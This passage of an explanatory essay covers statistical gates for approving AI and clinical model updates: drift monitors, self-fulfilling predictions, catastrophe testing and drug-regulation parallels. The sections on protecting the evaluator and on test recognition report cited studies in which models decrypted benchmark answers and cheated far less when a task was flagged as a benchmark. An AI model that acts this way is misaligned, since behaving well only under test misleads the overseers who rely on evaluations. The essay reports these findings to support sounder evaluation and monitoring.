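With ten strategies, 50 batches, λ at 0.7 and a penalty of 0.15 for declining, the limit is 0.30, twice the penalty. Feng assumes that drift in each period stays within a known bound. Under that assumption, a learning rate nearly three times as high gives the same limit. The method also needs correctly labelled, representative patients in every period.

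The ranking of the fixed strategies differed across four simulated settings. Repeated significance tests did well when the data were stable but badly when the data shifted each time a new version passed. Feng's method, which chooses among 12 strategies, matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four settings. On the intensive-care records, its average loss was about 0.08, slightly worse than the 0.075 from approving every update immediately.

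This guarantee is weaker than a trial's. In the simulations, Feng set the margin so that average loss could exceed the loss from declining by up to 60%. The method also doesn't limit the probability of ever approving a bad version.

### Alarms for drift

Developers can also keep their approval rule and add a monitor that raises an alarm when performance falls. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a few human-checked answers to adjust a larger number of AI judgements. Suppose an AI judge marks 10% of unchecked answers wrong. On the answers that people have also checked, the judge marks 9% wrong, but 16% are actually wrong. The monitor adds the seven-point difference to the 10% and estimates an error rate of 17%. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the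 average error since deployment exceeds the original error rate plus a tolerance.

The monitor needs an initial sample from normal conditions and some new correct answers at every step, but it makes no assumption about the kind of drift. In one experiment, the questions given to a language model became harder at step 200. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280, but the monitor did not raise an alarm until about step 500. A monitor that used only the checked answers took until step 530. Zhang and colleagues mostly allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, ten times the usual limit for a drug trial.

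A long good record makes this kind of monitor slower to detect a rise in errors. When the error rate jumped at step 200 and then stayed constant, the running average took 80 steps to pass the permitted level. If the same jump came after 1,000 good steps, the average would take 400.

In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that learns which changes to look for. Before each new document arrives, the monitor bets on how the documents have changed, and it wins if the new document differs from a stored sample in that way. They assume that documents are independent and that the stored sample predates any change. Their proof limits the average frequency of false alarms as the stored sample grows, though 30 stored documents were enough in their experiments.

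They tested it on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe, around the date of a known model update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed target. But the update had made the notes more concise, and many of the doctors considered it an improvement. Such an alarm shows that something changed, but somebody still has to find out whether the change did any harm.

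Drift is harder to detect when it is gradual or when the correct answers arrive late. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) had a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, below its limit of 5%, but took longer to detect drift that spread gradually. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a monitor that relied on correct answers detected a decline soon after it began if those answers were available immediately. With the delays of months or years that are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never raised an alarm during the simulation.

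A monitor can replace the assumption that future data will resemble the test data, provided correct answers keep arriving quickly enough. It limits how long a decline goes unnoticed, but it does not help patients affected before the alarm.

### Predictions that change the outcome

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) points out that drift can also be a sign that a system works, because a useful system changes the world around it. In performative feedback, a prediction changes what people do, and so changes the outcomes later used to judge the prediction.

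van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with good prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. Here is the example with invented numbers and 100 patients of each kind:

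| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Chance that the model ranks a survivor above a non-survivor | 60% | 71% |

(The last row counts ties as half.) Twenty more patients die and the model's measured accuracy goes up, so an update gate that compared accuracy before and after would register an improvement.

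The feedback can also run the other way. Suppose a score correctly gives some patients a 40% risk, and doctors treat everyone above 30%, which halves these patients' risk to 20%. If the developers refit the score on the new records, it gives these patients a 20% risk. The doctors then stop treating them, and their risk returns to 40%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this kind of update "naive model replacement". A larger sample would only make the misleading 20% estimate more precise.

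Sengupta replies with the fair point that a guarantee may still hold when a broken assumption removes its proof. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model. If doctors treated in proportion to the score, so that actual risk was 40% minus half the predicted risk, refitting would give predictions of 20%, then 30%, then 25%, and settle near 27%. With the treatment threshold at 30%, the predicted risk instead swings between 20% and 40% forever.

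Predictions that settle down can still be bad for patients. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a rule that denies ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted survival of 9%, doesn't get ECMO, and dies. After refitting, the prediction for such patients is 0%, which is stable and, under the rule, correct.

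A better reply is to test the model's effect on patient survival instead of its accuracy. Organisers can randomise whole hospitals to use the model or not, then compare how many patients survive. The null hypothesis then concerns survival, and the model's influence on doctors' decisions counts as part of its effect. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials where they are practical, but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

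Another option is to keep a hold-out group of patients whose doctors don't see the score, and refit the model on their records. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses the problem that these patients miss any benefit the score brings.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

A protected evaluator, like the one in the Statistical Gödel Machine, stops an agent from editing its own scores, but the agent may be able to inflate them in other ways. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised the web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

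Even without such access, an update can get a better score from the judge because of its style, a problem that Lonkar's correction addresses. The judge itself can also change, for instance when its supplier updates the underlying model. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses an e-process on a separate stream of "anchor" observations to tell drift in the system from drift in an AI judge. When nothing had drifted, this method raised a false alarm 3% of the time, compared with 67 to 75% for a common test repeated after every observation.

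Developers can largely satisfy this premise by scoring results that don't depend on persuasion, such as whether a program runs or a patient survives. Essays, advice and research plans often have no such result, and the certificate is then no more reliable than the judge.

### Systems that recognise a test

AI models now often detect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), cites Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't say how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

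*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Recognising a test is also separate from acting differently because of it, a distinction that *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines in 37 open models.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

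A small experiment by another blogger, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more worrying pattern. In a task that offered an obvious way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without that mention and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

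Even so, the numbers can be used to illustrate how this behaviour would affect a guarantee based on simulation. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time in use, and it recognises every test. With 35 cases of cheating in 500 simulated tasks, the 95% upper limit on the cheating rate is about 9%. More simulations would bring the limit closer to 7%, even further below the 34% rate in use. If the model recognised only half of the tests, the measured rate would be 20.5%, still far below 34%.

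Comparing two versions doesn't remove the problem, because they may react differently to tests. Fable 5.2 cheated 46 points less often than Fable 5.1 in runs that included a sentence mentioning a benchmark, and 23 points less often in runs without that sentence.

Developers can test a new version on a random share of real work, so the model has no difference between test and use to recognise, although its mistakes then have real consequences. They can also measure how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and use, as OpenAI has started to do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators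 often lack. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

This premise is safe to assume for a fixed statistical formula, but for a capable language model it now needs separate evidence, and running many simulated tests doesn't provide it.

### Rare catastrophes

An average score gives every task equal weight, so an agent that handles thousands of requests slightly better than its predecessor but once deletes a hospital's records may still score higher. Developers can test for such a catastrophe separately, but they need a great many trials.

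If the chance of a catastrophe is p per task, n tasks in a row will go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the chance is below p, testers need enough failure-free tasks to bring this probability down to 5%. That takes

n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

| Catastrophe rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
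| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 8 years |

Lonkar's corrected gate accepted no harmful candidates in 3,000 simulated series. By the rule of three, the true share of series with a harmful acceptance could still be as high as 0.1%.

Each new version needs its own trials, so a team that updates its agent monthly and runs 1,000 trials a day can't get beyond the third row. A lifetime error budget increases the number of trials needed. At the tenth attempt on the Statistical Gödel Machine's schedule, the 3 in the formula becomes 7.7. Even ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would offer little reassurance for a system that does a million tasks a day, since it could still cause a catastrophe about once a day.

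Testers need fewer trials if they know which tasks could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose one can happen only when the agent has permission to delete files, and the agent has that permission in one task in 1,000. Then 3,000 failure-free trials of such tasks are enough to rule out an overall rate of 1 in a million. This assumes that the other tasks can't lead to a catastrophe, and usually only a restriction on the agent's permissions can justify that assumption. For rare disasters, then, statistical testing mostly supports an argument that engineers have to make by other means.

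### When waiting also costs lives

Even if all six premises held, it might be wrong to limit false approvals so strictly. Suppose hospital software contributes to ten deaths a month, and the developers have a fix. They think there is an 80% chance that it would prevent eight of those deaths and a 20% chance that it would cause four more. Installing it now would save 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 lives a month on average. A three-month trial would show whether the fix works, but the deaths would continue during the trial.

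Over T months, installing the fix now saves 5.6T lives on average. Testing it for three months first, and installing it only if it works, saves an average of 6.4(T − 3). Installing it untested therefore saves more lives if the hospital will replace the software within 24 months. If staff would notice a bad fix within a month and could remove it, installing it now is better however long the software stays in use. A limit on false positives does not account for the deaths during the trial.

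The decision-theoretic alternative is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, counting the harm from bad approvals, the harm from delay and the value of further testing. Feng's method is partly decision-theoretic, since it is designed to minimise total loss instead of counting errors.

This approach has the same weakness as a Bayesian prior, because the probabilities usually come from the people who wrote the fix. In the example, if the true chance of success is below one in three, installing the fix does more harm than leaving the software alone. A Type I error limit doesn't depend on anyone's optimism, so it is worth keeping for ordinary improvements, where a delay does little harm.

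Fixes for known, dangerous faults deserve a separate route based on expected harm. The developers would have to define in advance which faults qualify, or they would soon label every update a safety fix, and someone outside the development team should estimate the chance that a fix will work. Often the developers could also switch off the faulty function while the trial runs.

### How drug regulators cope

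Most of these premises fail for drugs as well:

| Premise | How it can fail for a drug | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is a null hypothesis | A side effect that nobody expected | Surveillance after approval |
| Test data represent future use | Later patients are older or sicker | Labelling, and a second trial elsewhere |
| The treatment doesn't change what testers judge it by | Use of an antibiotic spreads resistant bacteria | Monitoring of resistance |
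| The evaluator is out of reach | The company runs its own trial | Blinding and independent committees |
| Behaviour is the same in tests and in use | Patients take their pills more reliably during a trial | Studies of routine care |
| Average error is what matters | One patient in 10,000 has liver failure | Surveillance and warnings on the label |

The FDA has traditionally asked for two convincing trials, though it often accepts one with supporting evidence. Replication protects against luck and the peculiarities of one set of hospitals. It would help less with an AI model that can detect when it is being tested, because the model may detect the second test too.

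Labelling limits the claim to the patients and doses the company studied, though doctors in many countries may prescribe a drug outside its label. Software has an advantage here because developers can program it to refuse cases outside its tested range.

Surveillance catches much of what trials miss. FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 based on valid tests of whether it relieved pain. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Five years is a long time to find such a problem, but the drug did not change during those years, so the evidence from each year applied to the same drug.

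Balcarcel and colleagues argue that approval before use isn't enough for medical models that keep changing, and call for frequent checks afterwards. But changing the product also weakens these checks. Suppose a version harms one patient in 10,000, and 5,000 patients use the software each month. It would take about 30,000 patients, or six months of use, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If the maker releases a new version every month, no version lasts that long. The maker could combine the records of six versions, but only by assuming that no update affected the rate of that harm.
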